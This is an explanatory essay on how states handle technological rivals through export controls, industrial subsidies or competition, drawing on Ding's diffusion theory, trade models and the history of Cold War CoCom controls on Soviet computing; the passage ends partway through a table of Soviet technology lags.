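# Restricting, matching or out-competing a rival in frontier technology

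## Three ways to handle a technological rival, and what leadership means

Technological rivalry between states is competition over who invents, makes and uses the technologies on which wealth and military strength depend. During the Cold War the United States and its allies tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union. In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japan, an ally, would overtake them in electronics and computing. Since the late 2010s the main rivalry has been between the United States and China, and it centres on semiconductors and artificial intelligence (AI).

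A government that fears losing its technological lead has three broad choices. Restricting means denying the rival inputs, knowledge or customers. The usual instrument is an export control, which forbids selling listed goods, software or knowledge abroad without a government licence. Matching means responding to the rival's investment with comparable public or private investment, for example by subsidising chip factories. Out-competing means winning buyers and users with better, cheaper or more available products. Firms do most of this, but a government can help, for instance by lending money to their foreign customers.

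Most governments mix the three. In a speech in September 2022, for example, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, named four pillars of American technology policy: investment in science and industry, recruitment of technical talent, protection of American advantages, and work with allies (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden had signed the month before, combines matching and restricting. It provides $52 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research, and it limits what firms that take the money may then invest in China. The following spring, Sullivan presented the spending side as a "modern industrial and innovation strategy" for the United States and its partners together (Sullivan 2023, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*).

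The choices can also undercut one another. When an American firm sells a chip to a Chinese customer, the revenue pays for research on the next chip, which helps the firm stay ahead, but the sale also adds to a rival's computing capacity. *Walk the Line*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces the dilemma to Bill Perry, a defence under secretary who later became secretary of defence. Perry saw that the armed forces had come to depend on information technology from private firms, and that military orders were only a small part of those firms' revenue, so the firms needed exports to stay healthy. If the government refused them an export licence, they could fall to second or third place while foreign competitors took the market and the profits.

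The same dispute now surrounds Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that supporters of looser controls would rather keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's programming tools than push them towards chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. The piece opposes their view, so this is an opponent's account of it.

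### The vocabulary of export controls

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale or class of sales. The exporter states what it wants to ship, to whom and for what use, and officials approve, refuse or attach conditions. Most hard cases involve dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The same processor, for example, can run a weather forecast or a weapons simulation. Some controls depend on the product and others on the buyer. The main American tool for controlling sales to particular buyers is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which firms may sell controlled items only under licence.

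A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut off everyone else. Controls are most effective at chokepoints, but the United States and its allies do not hold all of them. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) argues that Chinese leaders have sought "nodes of leverage" such as processed rare earths, drug ingredients and batteries. China has already withheld rare earths and magnets during trade disputes.

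Export controls are meant to hold back another country's capabilities, whereas economic sanctions are meant to change its government's behaviour. *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence*, an annotated bibliography (Kline and Hwang, 2021), credits this distinction to a scholar named Førland, who also offered a test of what is worth controlling. Førland considered an item most strategic when it would cost the importing country relatively most to make for itself. This test puts less weight on whether an item looks military than on the difficulty of substitution, which means replacing a denied input with a domestic product, a third country's product or a different method. A Pentagon panel reached a related conclusion in 1976, when it urged officials to guard design and manufacturing know-how ahead of finished products.

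### Time lag, market share and rate of use

A claim that one country leads in a technology needs a measure. One measure is the time lag, which is how long the follower takes to reach what the leader has already done. Another is market share, which is each country's portion of world sales or output. A third is the rate of use, which is the proportion of a country's people or firms that have adopted the technology.

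A country can lead on one measure and trail on another. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* ranks the United States first in AI innovation but 21st in adoption. In early 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 31.3% of Americans aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product, compared with 63.4% of people in Singapore and 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates. The United States still has far more users than either country because its population is much larger. In batteries, the United States has a weak market share, as China makes more than 70% of the world's lithium-ion batteries, according to Sullivan.

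THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that the United States had a higher rate of AI use than China in Microsoft's 2025 edition, 26.3% to 15.4%. This comparison needs some caution because Microsoft starts from data that its own software sends back, then adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. The method is probably weakest where people rely on domestic apps and on phones that run no Microsoft software, as is likely in China. It also counts anyone who used a product during the period, whether once or all day.

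### Three explanations of leadership

One explanation for why a country leads is product quality, since people adopt what works well for them. AI use in South Korea surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than its predecessors. Microsoft links faster adoption in Japan to a similar improvement in Japanese. On a standard test of general knowledge, accuracy in Japanese rose from about 50% with a 2023 model to about 80% with a 2024 model. Japan's rate of use rose 3.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 worldwide. However, new national policies took effect in Japan at about the same time, so the increase cannot be attributed to quality alone. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells AI products.

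A second explanation is state support, which covers subsidies, cheap credit, public purchases, public research and protected markets. In China, Sullivan writes, state banks, procurement and regulation all support the same goals. The government subsidises many fiercely competing firms, accepts that most will fail and much capital will be wasted, and ends up with a few that can dominate a world market. This overlaps with the first explanation, since a firm that survives this competition may well sell the best or cheapest product.

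The third explanation is diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy after its invention. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives the fullest account of it in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The book examines why some states did better than others at adopting new technologies at scale, according to a summary of the same title by the Elliott School (2024), Ding's own faculty.

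### Ding's diffusion theory

Ding contrasts the theory with the leading-sector view. In the political scientist Daniel Drezner's version, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a country becomes dominant by nearly monopolizing innovation in the fastest-growing new industries. The standard examples are British cotton textiles, German chemicals and Japanese consumer electronics.

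Ding holds that general-purpose technologies matter most. These technologies keep improving, have uses across most of the economy and prompt further inventions in each industry that uses them. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an interview for the Economic Innovation Group, Ding explains that electric cars do not qualify because they have one main use, transport. Advances in AI will change how firms make and run electric cars, but advances in electric cars do little for AI.

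Ding argues that no country can monopolise innovation in a field as broad as electricity or AI, so advantage goes to the country that spreads the technology most widely at home. In *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, a podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, he names four ways the two theories differ.

| | Leading-sector view | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the technology changes national fortunes | Almost at once, while the new industry grows fast | After decades, once other industries have reorganised around it |
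| Which phase decides | Invention and first commercial use | Spread across the whole economy |
| Where growth appears | In one or two industries | In most industries |
| What institutions should do | Train the best experts and stop inventions from leaking | Widen the base of engineering skill |

The last row has most of the policy content. Ding calls the necessary institutions "skill infrastructure", meaning education and training that produce many competent engineers in the relevant field. Engineers turn scattered know-how into standard practice, which lets ordinary firms adopt technology they could not have invented. Ding also stresses openness to trade and foreign ideas, because even advanced economies get most of their productivity gains from abroad.

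The evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands by using iron machinery across many industries. France also produced many of the period's major inventions, and the Dutch already had cheap coal when the machinery began to spread, so neither invention nor coal explains the gap well. Ding attributes Britain's advantage to the number of people who understood applied mechanics, many of whom had learned it at night lectures in mechanics' institutes.

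In the second, from 1870 to 1913, Germany led in chemistry, and Americans sent their best chemistry students there for doctorates. The United States still took the lead in productivity, because it trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. Such gains can be slow, as they were with electricity. Factory owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts, with little benefit. Some then used separate motors to drive groups of machines. The large gains came only when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit. The whole process took about four decades.

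Japan is the test case because the two theories predict different outcomes there. By the 1980s Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics and some semiconductor components. The leading-sector view implied that Japan would overtake the United States, but that didn't happen. American firms spread computers through more of the economy, including services, where Japan lagged. Ding attributes part of the difference to American universities setting their own software engineering courses, whereas Japan's education ministry tried to direct the curriculum. In a statistical chapter, Ding then looks for the same link between software skills and computer use in a wider set of countries.

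Ding's argument is narrower than the book's title might suggest, explaining how technology drove a country's rise in the cases where it did and leaving out geography and many other factors. Ding expects the pattern to hold for AI and judges the United States better placed than China to spread the technology. Ding dates AI from 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest, and expects no large effect on productivity in any country before 2030. Usage figures like Microsoft's don't resolve the question, because Ding distinguishes trying a chatbot from the deeper adoption that requires a firm to reorganise its work. A stronger challenge is that AI now helps to build better AI, which might shorten the delay. Ding considers this view reasonable but still expects people and organisations to determine how long it takes.

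*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a review roundtable in which Ding replies to several objections. Drezner agrees that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors but doubts that the theory helps with looking ahead, because nobody can be sure which technology will prove general-purpose. Some twenty years ago, many people expected it to be nanotechnology. Ding answers that there are early signs. For example, patents that cite machine-learning patents come from a much wider range of fields than those that cite biotechnology patents. Drezner also objects that the book leaves out politics, and that few politicians will invest for benefits that are decades away. Ding partly concedes this, since the benefits of diffusion are spread thinly across many people, while a favoured industry has every reason to lobby.

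Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a problem that is probably more serious. Ding never specifies in advance which institutions count as good skill infrastructure, and so risks finding it wherever diffusion succeeded. Ding replies that the institutions change form, from night lectures to computer science degrees, but serve the same function. This clarifies the concept but does not remove the risk. The cross-country statistics do more to reduce it, because they do not depend on selecting institutions from countries already known to have won.

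David Kang disputes the Japanese case. He argues that Japan had too few people ever to match total American output, whereas China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American output per head to do so. Ding responds that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came close, with output per head peaking in the early 1990s at about 85% of the American level and total output at 71%. The two figures must use different price bases, since a country with half the people and 85% of the income per head would have an economy a little over two-fifths as large. Kang is right that Japan was unlikely to become the larger economy, but population does not explain why it failed to become the more productive one, which was Ding's question.

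### From a relative lead to the largest possible lead

Ding complains that the leading-sector view leads American policymakers to worry too much about inventions leaking to China. In a speech in September 2022, Sullivan set out the policy Ding has in mind. The United States had previously sought only a "relative" advantage over competitors in key technologies, on a "sliding scale" that required it to stay a couple of generations ahead. Under that rule, officials can allow better exports as the frontier advances. Sullivan said this was not enough for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, where the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The new aim has no natural stopping point. Sullivan also widened the purpose of export controls, saying that those on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had shown that controls could harm an adversary as well as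 prevent it from acquiring technology.

The controls were to be limited in the number of technologies they covered, an approach Sullivan called a "small yard" with a "high fence". According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the United States would cut off only advanced technology with military relevance and let other trade with China continue. Sullivan still defended the approach in 2026, citing controls on chips and on specialised biotechnology equipment, and limits on American investment in Chinese quantum computing.

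Critics doubt that the yard can stay small. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues that it has gradually grown to include large parts of the semiconductor and advanced computing industries. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) argues that the strategy's goal of fundamentally changing the geopolitics of technology conflicts with its goal of leaving the world economic order intact. Ding's categories help explain the difficulty. If computing is a general-purpose technology, controls on its most advanced part affect many civilian industries, however short the list of controlled items.

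### Four questions for any such policy

Kline and Hwang conclude from the Cold War literature that one country's controls are futile when the rival can easily buy the same technology from another country. Whether controls work therefore depends largely on whether allies impose them too, and on how quickly the rival can learn to make the technology itself.

A rival has to absorb the technology it obtains, and a machine is worth much less to a country without the engineers to run, copy and improve it. Soviet intelligence agencies spent decades acquiring foreign technology, yet Sullivan, citing Ding, holds that the Soviet Union failed to put inventions to use across its economy.

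Each approach has drawbacks for the country that adopts it. Restricting a rival can reduce the revenue of the country's own firms, weaken them against foreign competitors and anger allies whose industries also suffer. Matching a rival costs public money, some of which will go to projects that fail. Out-competing through exports may give the rival useful equipment.

Kline and Hwang regard export controls as a way to delay a rival, not to stop it permanently. Estimating the length of the delay requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the controls. One study in their bibliography, by Morgan and Schwebach, finds that in most cases a country that imposes sanctions gets about the result it would have got without them. Sullivan uses similar reasoning to defend the chip controls, arguing that they cannot have caused China's ambition to build a domestic semiconductor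 industry because Chinese leaders had made it a top priority before anyone in Washington considered the controls. The controls may still have sped up progress toward that goal by giving Chinese firms a reason to buy from domestic suppliers they had previously passed over.

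## What economic models predict for each choice

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much the comparison between the three choices depends on the time horizon. The home country starts 12 months ahead of its rival, and both normally make 12 months of progress a year, so the lead stays at 12 months if neither country acts.

If the home country restricts its rival, the rival makes only nine months of progress in the first year. It then finds substitutes, and its pace rises by a month each year until it reaches 14 months in year six. Home firms lose sales and have less to spend on research, which limits the home country to 11.5 months of progress a year. If the home country matches its rival instead, extra investment raises its pace to 13 months, but the rival responds and also makes 13 months of progress a year from year two. Out-competing adds half a month a year to the lead, after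 subtracting what the rival gains from the products it buys.

| Lead in months at the end of year (invented numbers) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting | 14.5 | 16 | 16.5 | 16 | 14.5 | 12 |
| Matching | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Out-competing | 12.5 | 13 | 13.5 | 14 | 14.5 | 15 |

Restricting gives the longest lead for the first four years, ties with out-competing in year five and comes last in year six. A government that cares about the whole period might still prefer restricting, because its average lead over the six year-ends is 14.9 months, compared with 13.75 for out-competing and 13 for matching.

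Modest changes to the rates also change the ranking. If home firms lost no sales from restricting, the lead after year six would be 15 months, the same as from out-competing. If the rival found substitutes half as fast, the lead from restricting would be 19.5 months. Matching would also give a 15-month lead if the rival took until year four to respond.

A government might care about more than its lead. Matching gives the home country 78 months of progress in six years, whereas restricting gives it 69, so restricting can leave a country further ahead of its rival but with worse technology than it would have had by matching. Economists usually judge policies by real income, meaning what a country's people can afford to buy. Their models are also meant to explain the rates that the example assumes.

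### Steering a rival's research

The usual economic case for supporting an industry rests on a market failure, such as inventors capturing only part of the value of their ideas. *Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy* (Bai, Jin and Lu, 2025) examines whether a government would still want to intervene without a market failure. In the paper's baseline model, workers move freely between research and production, and private firms do exactly as much research as an ideal planner would choose. Trade does not change the share of workers in research, because the larger market raises the reward for an invention by as much as foreign competition lowers it.

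A government would still intervene, because its policies affect what foreigners find worth inventing. The home country benefits when foreign researchers improve the goods it imports, and it can lose when they improve the goods it exports. It therefore sets higher tariffs in sectors where it has a comparative advantage, meaning those where it is relatively most productive. The tariffs shrink the market for foreign versions of these goods, so foreign researchers turn to other sectors. If technology were fixed, the government would have no research to redirect, and a uniform tariff would be enough.

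In a conference version of the paper, Bai and colleagues apply this to a rise in world demand for semiconductors. In a model with only two countries, the United States raises its tariff on Chinese chips while China lowers its tariff on American ones. If both also export chips to the rest of the world, each raises its tariff on the other's chips. Each also taxes textiles from third countries, which makes textiles more attractive to its rival and draws the rival's researchers away from chips.

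A country has another reason to intervene while its own technology is still developing. If foreigners move workers from research into production, their goods become cheaper, which lowers the cost of research at home. The home government can encourage this shift with export taxes that make its goods expensive now relative to later. Higher prices today raise the foreign interest rate, which makes research less attractive because its rewards come later. They also lower real wages abroad, which makes research cheaper there, so the policy works only if the interest-rate effect is stronger.

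However, the plan requires a promise about future taxes, which a government that cannot bind itself will be tempted to break. Such a government subsidises research at home instead, so foreigners expect better and cheaper imports in future and have less reason to invest now. The subsidy ends once technology settles at its long-run level, so this is an argument for temporary support.

Two important limits of the baseline model are that the foreign government does not respond and knowledge does not cross borders. When Bai and colleagues allow retaliation, the home country chooses milder tariffs and both countries end up worse off. *Tariffs and Technological Hegemony* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which clusters of high-tech firms earn extra profits for their host country. Tariffs on high-tech imports can shift innovation towards home firms, but the rest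 of the world loses more than the home country gains. The home country can also lose if it designs the tariffs badly or others retaliate.

### Knowledge that travels with goods

Export controls are largely meant to keep knowledge from reaching a rival, so a model of them has to let knowledge cross borders. Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, build such a model with 17 economies and the rest of the world. In their model, trade gives firms larger markets, and so more reason to do research, and it lets countries learn from the goods they import.

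The researchers measure learning by counting how often patents in one country cite patents from another. To estimate how trade affects learning, they use changes in trade that had an outside cause, because a country that learns quickly may trade more as a result. For instance, better aircraft increased trade most between countries separated by long sea routes and in goods with a high value for their weight. In the estimate they use, 10% more trade leads to about 3% more citations.

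The simulation represents American export controls as a 30% tax on exports to China in six broad sectors that contain dual-use goods, including chemicals, machinery, and computers and electronics. Real income falls by 0.39% in China and 0.06% in the United States. American firms in these sectors do less research because they have lost customers. Chinese firms in some of the sectors do more because they face less competition, but this does not make up for the lost knowledge. In computers and electronics, the sector closest to the current dispute, Chinese research falls by 1.2%.

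The level of technology falls in both countries, but much more in China. In computers and electronics, it falls by 2.2% in China and 0.1% in the United States. The controls therefore widen the US lead but do not make the United States richer. In a 2026 version of the study, Ma and colleagues again find slower technological progress in both countries.

These results compare long-run states, so they do not show how the lead would change from year to year. The controls permanently lower the level of technology, but long-run growth returns to its old rate. Treating the controls as a tax may also understate their cost to the United States because, unlike a refused licence, a tax raises revenue.

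Ma and colleagues also calculate which policies towards China would serve the United States best. The table gives the change in each country's real income.

| Policy | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 30% tax on dual-use exports | −0.06% | −0.39% |
| 100% tax on dual-use exports | −0.05% | −0.82% |
| Trade taxes and subsidies that maximise American income | +3.95% | +6.49% |
| The same, with production subsidies at home | +11.58% | +6.97% |
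| Trade taxes and subsidies if the United States also wants China to lose | +1.43% | −1.05% |

A United States that cared only about its own income would subsidise exports to China, by 65% in computers and electronics, because the extra sales would encourage American research. If it could also subsidise production at home, the export subsidy in that sector would almost disappear. In the last row, the United States values a 1% fall in Chinese income as much as a 0.1% rise in its own. Even this mild preference replaces the subsidy on computer exports with a 500% tax, the highest rate allowed in the model, and US income is about 2.5 percentage points lower than under the policy that maximises it.

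The direction of these results is probably more reliable than their size. In the model, the export subsidy nearly quintuples American research in computers and electronics, far beyond anything in the data. The model also assumes that returns to research diminish very slowly. It has doubling the number of researchers produce about 87% more ideas, whereas the earlier studies that Ma and colleagues cite imply closer to 46%. They chose the higher figure to keep the model consistent with those studies in another respect, but it makes any policy that expands research look better.

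Import tariffs have a different effect from export controls. When Ma and colleagues combine the 30% export tax with a 30% American tariff on Chinese goods and a 10% Chinese tariff in return, American income rises by 0.62% and Chinese income falls by 1.26%. Adding tariffs on America's other trading partners reduces the American gain to 0.37%.

### A research subsidy or a tariff

In the 1970s Japan and other competitors were catching up quickly with the United States. American residents filed 70% of US patent applications in 1975 and about 55% ten years later. In 1981 the federal government introduced a tax credit for research, and several states followed. *Innovation and Trade Policy in a Globalized World* (Akcigit, Ates and Impullitti, 2026) compares the credit with the tariffs the government could have raised instead.

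In one economic model, an American and a foreign firm compete to make the better version of each product, and new firms can replace either of them. Because of transport costs and tariffs, a firm must be clearly better than its competitor to sell abroad. Firms put the most effort into research when they have just lost their home market and could win it back ("defensive research"), and when they are close to breaking into the foreign market ("expansionary research"). American patent data show peaks at about the same two points.

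A tariff protects a firm's profits but gives it less reason to do defensive research. It also makes buyers use inferior domestic goods. In a 2018 draft, Akcigit and colleagues find that a 20% increase in tariffs raises American consumption by up to 0.2% over the first decade but causes substantial losses later. If other countries retaliate, American firms also lose export markets and have less reason to do expansionary research, so the best trade policy is to keep trade as free as possible.

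The tax credit takes longer to produce a gain. It raised the effective subsidy for American research from about 5% to about 19% of the research's cost. In a 2021 draft, Akcigit and colleagues find small losses at first, because the subsidy costs money and pushes up wages, but over three decades the gain is equivalent to 0.4% of consumption a year. The best subsidy is larger over longer horizons, because firms build on earlier inventions, and smaller when trade is freer, because foreign competition already pushes firms to innovate.

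The short-run case for a tariff is fragile. In Akcigit and colleagues' 2021 draft, the best tariff is zero at every horizon, but in the published article it is positive for horizons shorter than a decade and zero for longer ones. In all three versions, tariffs do badly in the long run.

The result for the tax credit was also favourable partly because other major countries did not significantly change their research subsidies in the early 1980s, so the United States did not face a subsidy race. In the invented example, this would be like the home country raising its pace to 13 months while the rival stayed at 12.

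### Subsidies when users attract users

Some products become more valuable as more people use them. Drivers of electric cars benefit when there are enough other drivers to make chargers worth building, and programmers benefit when others write software for the same chip. Economists call this a network externality because each buyer ignores the benefit to everyone else.

Hashimzade and Sun (2026), in *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, study two firms, one at home and one abroad, that both sell to home buyers. Each government can subsidise its own firm's research, and the home government can tax the foreign firm's sales. The strength of the network effect is *b*. Selling more of a product normally pushes its price down, and *b* is the fraction of this fall that the network effect cancels. If the two products are unrelated, the best home subsidy, as a share of research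 costs, is

*s* = 1 / (1 + 2(1 − *b*)).

The best subsidy is a third with no network effect and a half when *b* is 0.5. Research that lowers a firm's costs also benefits its buyers, because the firm sells more at a lower price, but the firm ignores this benefit when it decides how much research to do. The best subsidy equals the buyers' share of the total gain. Without a network effect, buyers gain half as much as the firm, which is a third of the total. When *b* is 0.5, they gain as much as the firm, which is half of the total.

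When the two products compete, a larger subsidy in one country gives the other a reason to raise its own. In Hashimzade and Sun's numerical examples, this subsidy race leaves the two countries worse off in total if network effects are weak and the products are similar, because each subsidy mainly takes sales from the other country's firm. Both countries can gain when network effects are strong and the products barely compete. The home government may then subsidise imports, because its consumers benefit from wider use of the foreign product.

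The model covers a single period, so an early lead in users cannot grow into a dominant position later. All its buyers live in the home country, so it leaves out competition for customers in third countries. Both omissions matter for out-competing a rival, because they may cause the formula to understate the value of winning users early.

### Whether a small lead in AI would compound

None of these economic models includes a technology that can do research. AI can, and some argue for restricting a rival on this basis, even if the effect is temporary. The country with the best AI systems can use them to build better ones sooner, so a small lead might grow until the rival could no longer catch up. On this view, the 16.5-month lead in year three of the invented example could be worth more than the 15-month lead in year six.

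In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, a technology fellow at Asia Society, rejects a version of this argument that he describes as the dominant view in Washington. Its supporters believe the first country to reach artificial general intelligence will gain a lasting and perhaps permanent advantage, so they want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China chips.

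Faster progress does not by itself lengthen a lead measured in time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI capability doubles every year in both countries and the rival is 12 months behind. The leader goes from 2 to 4 to 8 while the rival goes from 1 to 2 to 4. The gap in capability grows from 1 to 4, but the rival is still 12 months behind. For the time lag to grow, the leader needs an advantage that the rival will still lack when it reaches the leader's current level, such as more compute or methods the rival cannot copy. The case for using chip controls to gain time is therefore strongest if a shortage of compute, rather than ideas, holds the rival back.

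Critics reply that rivals soon catch up. Graylin notes that estimates of China's lag have fallen from 12–14 months to 2–3, even as the United States tightened its controls. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes a similar point against governments that would drop safety rules to win the race. AI is software and spreads quickly, and the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

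This is good evidence that leads in AI have been short so far, but weaker evidence about the future. People still led AI research in the years it covers, and the argument for compounding is about what happens when AI does most of the research. A shrinking gap also doesn't prove that the controls failed, since it might have shrunk faster without them. Graylin accepts that in a conflict some controls could provide time to strengthen defences and coordinate with allies. But a lead has to last long enough to use, and Graylin points out that the American military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for national security work.

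## Western controls on computers for the Soviet Union, 1949–1994

The Cold War provides the longest record of a rival trying to get around export controls. In 1949 Congress passed the Export Control Act, and the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. By the 1980s the Soviet Union was years behind in every main type of computer. Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, political scientists at Dartmouth College, argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that the Soviet economy held back Soviet computing more than CoCom did. Others think the controls gave the West valuable time.

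### How CoCom agreed what to control

CoCom's members were the United States, Japan and nearly all of NATO. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the total to 17. CoCom had no treaty because several governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned technologies, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

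Those laws differed. Some governments could control products but not technical data, according to the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), a Pentagon advisory study better known as the Bucy report. Galeev and Sastry point out in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that only the United States controlled re-exports, the resale of its goods by a buyer in another country.

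A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, but had to show that the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to end up in military use. During the détente of the 1970s, members made thousands of such requests a year. The Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped Soviet engineers improve the guidance of ballistic missiles. As Washington asked for more exceptions, its allies did too, and some members ignored the rules altogether. *Export Controls*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the allies were unhappy with slow American decisions and considered the American position inflexible.

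### From finished products to know-how

Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired the 1976 study. Four groups of specialists from industry and government examined airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and all four concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered most. A country that learns to make computers gains more than it would from buying one, because it can build on what it has learned and the seller can never take the knowledge back. The panel thought that taking a product apart rarely revealed how to manufacture it.

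The panel ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by effectiveness. Turnkey factories, which a foreign firm builds and hands over ready to run, came first, followed by licences with extensive teaching, and then joint ventures. Ordinary product sales, brochures and trade exhibitions came near the bottom. The panel wanted tight control of the most effective methods and much looser control of product sales, except for items of direct military importance. It also singled out "keystone" equipment, the one specialised machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line.

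The panel's advice also depended on how the United States had gained its lead. Where both countries were making small improvements along the same path, the panel expected the lag to shrink regardless of controls, because the follower also learns from general knowledge as it spreads. Officials could therefore approve exports of older technology once it offered the buyer little. Where the United States had made a sudden advance, the panel advised officials to refuse to export any key element of it.

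The panel meant these priorities to save effort. The American licensing office was receiving more than 200 applications a day, about a tenth of them for Communist countries, and gave product sales as much attention as deals that transferred know-how. But the new focus helped the controls expand. The Pentagon drew up a list of critical technologies in 15 broad areas, including software, sensors and computer networking. Such know-how serves both civilian and military products, so controls on it are harder to define narrowly than controls on a particular machine.

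### The decision to copy IBM

In the late 1950s Soviet computer scientists were serious competitors to Western ones, but Soviet industry struggled to mass-produce their designs. In 1967 the Soviet leadership resolved to import foreign computers as part of a plan to increase production. The resolution came within months of an American decision to allow licences for low-performance computer production lines in Eastern Europe (Cappiello, *Minding the Gap*, history thesis, 2010). The Soviet government moved money from domestic computer research to foreign licences and hardware, and much original work stopped.

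The main product of the new policy was the Unified System, or Ryad, a family of mainframe computers that the Soviet Union developed with its Eastern European allies. The first generation was modeled on IBM's System/360 and the second on its System/370. According to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), copying a proven design was a low-risk choice that avoided much of the cost of research and most of the cost of writing software. Soviet users could run most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978.

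The disadvantage of copying was that Soviet engineers had to wait for IBM to make each machine first. In both generations, the first Soviet models went into use seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one".

Cappiello argues that Western controls and Soviet policy together widened the gap. On this account, however, part of the damage came from relaxing the controls, which made foreign technology look like an easy alternative to domestic research. Soviet designs also might not have done better, since the same factories would have built them. Lack of money does not seem to have been the main problem. Time magazine reported that the Soviet Union put $10 billion into its computer industry between 1970 and 1975, and that the industry had an estimated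 80 plants and 300,000 workers.

### What happened to foreign equipment

Western governments refused some sales, as when the Carter administration denied a licence for the Cyber 76, a powerful American computer. Soviet agencies often obtained restricted technology illegally. The KGB set up Directorate T in 1963 to acquire Western equipment, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its officers were working on technology theft worldwide. They placed agents in Western firms, bribed customs officials and set up dummy companies. John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. According to Galeev and Sastry, a semiconductor-smuggling operation in 1977–80 and the diversion of an American VAX computer in 1983 directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design.

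Getting a machine into the country did not ensure that anyone used it well. Galeev and Sastry, drawing on Soviet archives, describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Ministries also asked several intelligence agencies for identical machines. Merton reports in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that a 1975 survey found many of the 4,000 photocopiers Xerox had sold the Soviet Union years earlier sitting idle, while 85% of design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper.

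A memory factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, is a better test because it was a turnkey plant, the kind of transfer that the Bucy panel had ranked highest. A Japanese firm handed it over in December 1976 with enough documentation to build duplicates. The plant could produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, less than 5% of its capacity. In its report, the CIA blamed the shortfall on poor Soviet metals and found no fault with the Japanese equipment. The product was also nearly obsolete, as the Japanese firm stopped making that type of memory in 1976.

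### The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned company, sold Soviet buyers computer-controlled milling equipment that CoCom banned. Norway's trade ministry recorded the goods as spare parts for a civilian facility, and Japan's trade ministry listed them as older models outside the controls. The suppliers updated and adjusted the software at Soviet sites between 1982 and 1984. A Leningrad shipyard used the equipment to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track.

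Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet approaches but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar machines in breach of the rules. French officials defended those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

Lind and Mastanduno write that the United States discovered the new propellers in 1987. Merton says the sale was exposed in 1982, but that date is hard to reconcile with two more years of visits by the suppliers. The United States imposed sanctions on both companies. Galeev and Sastry consider this the only evasion that provoked a strong American response, which they attribute partly to fear of Japanese competition.

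The sale was worth $17 million, and an American estimate put the damage at $30 billion. Merton considers that estimate exaggerated because it rested mainly on the claim that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet. Even so, the case supports the Bucy panel's concern about keystone equipment. Soviet shipbuilders could already build submarines, and a few precise machines let them fix one of the submarines' main weaknesses.

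### How far behind the Soviet Union was

The CIA's 1985 report gives the most detailed estimates of the lag. Its analysts matched Soviet civilian products with American ones that did the same job and counted the years between their first deliveries.

| Technology | Soviet lag in years | Example of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 | Chips of the same capacity |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 | Soviet versions of Intel and AMD designs |
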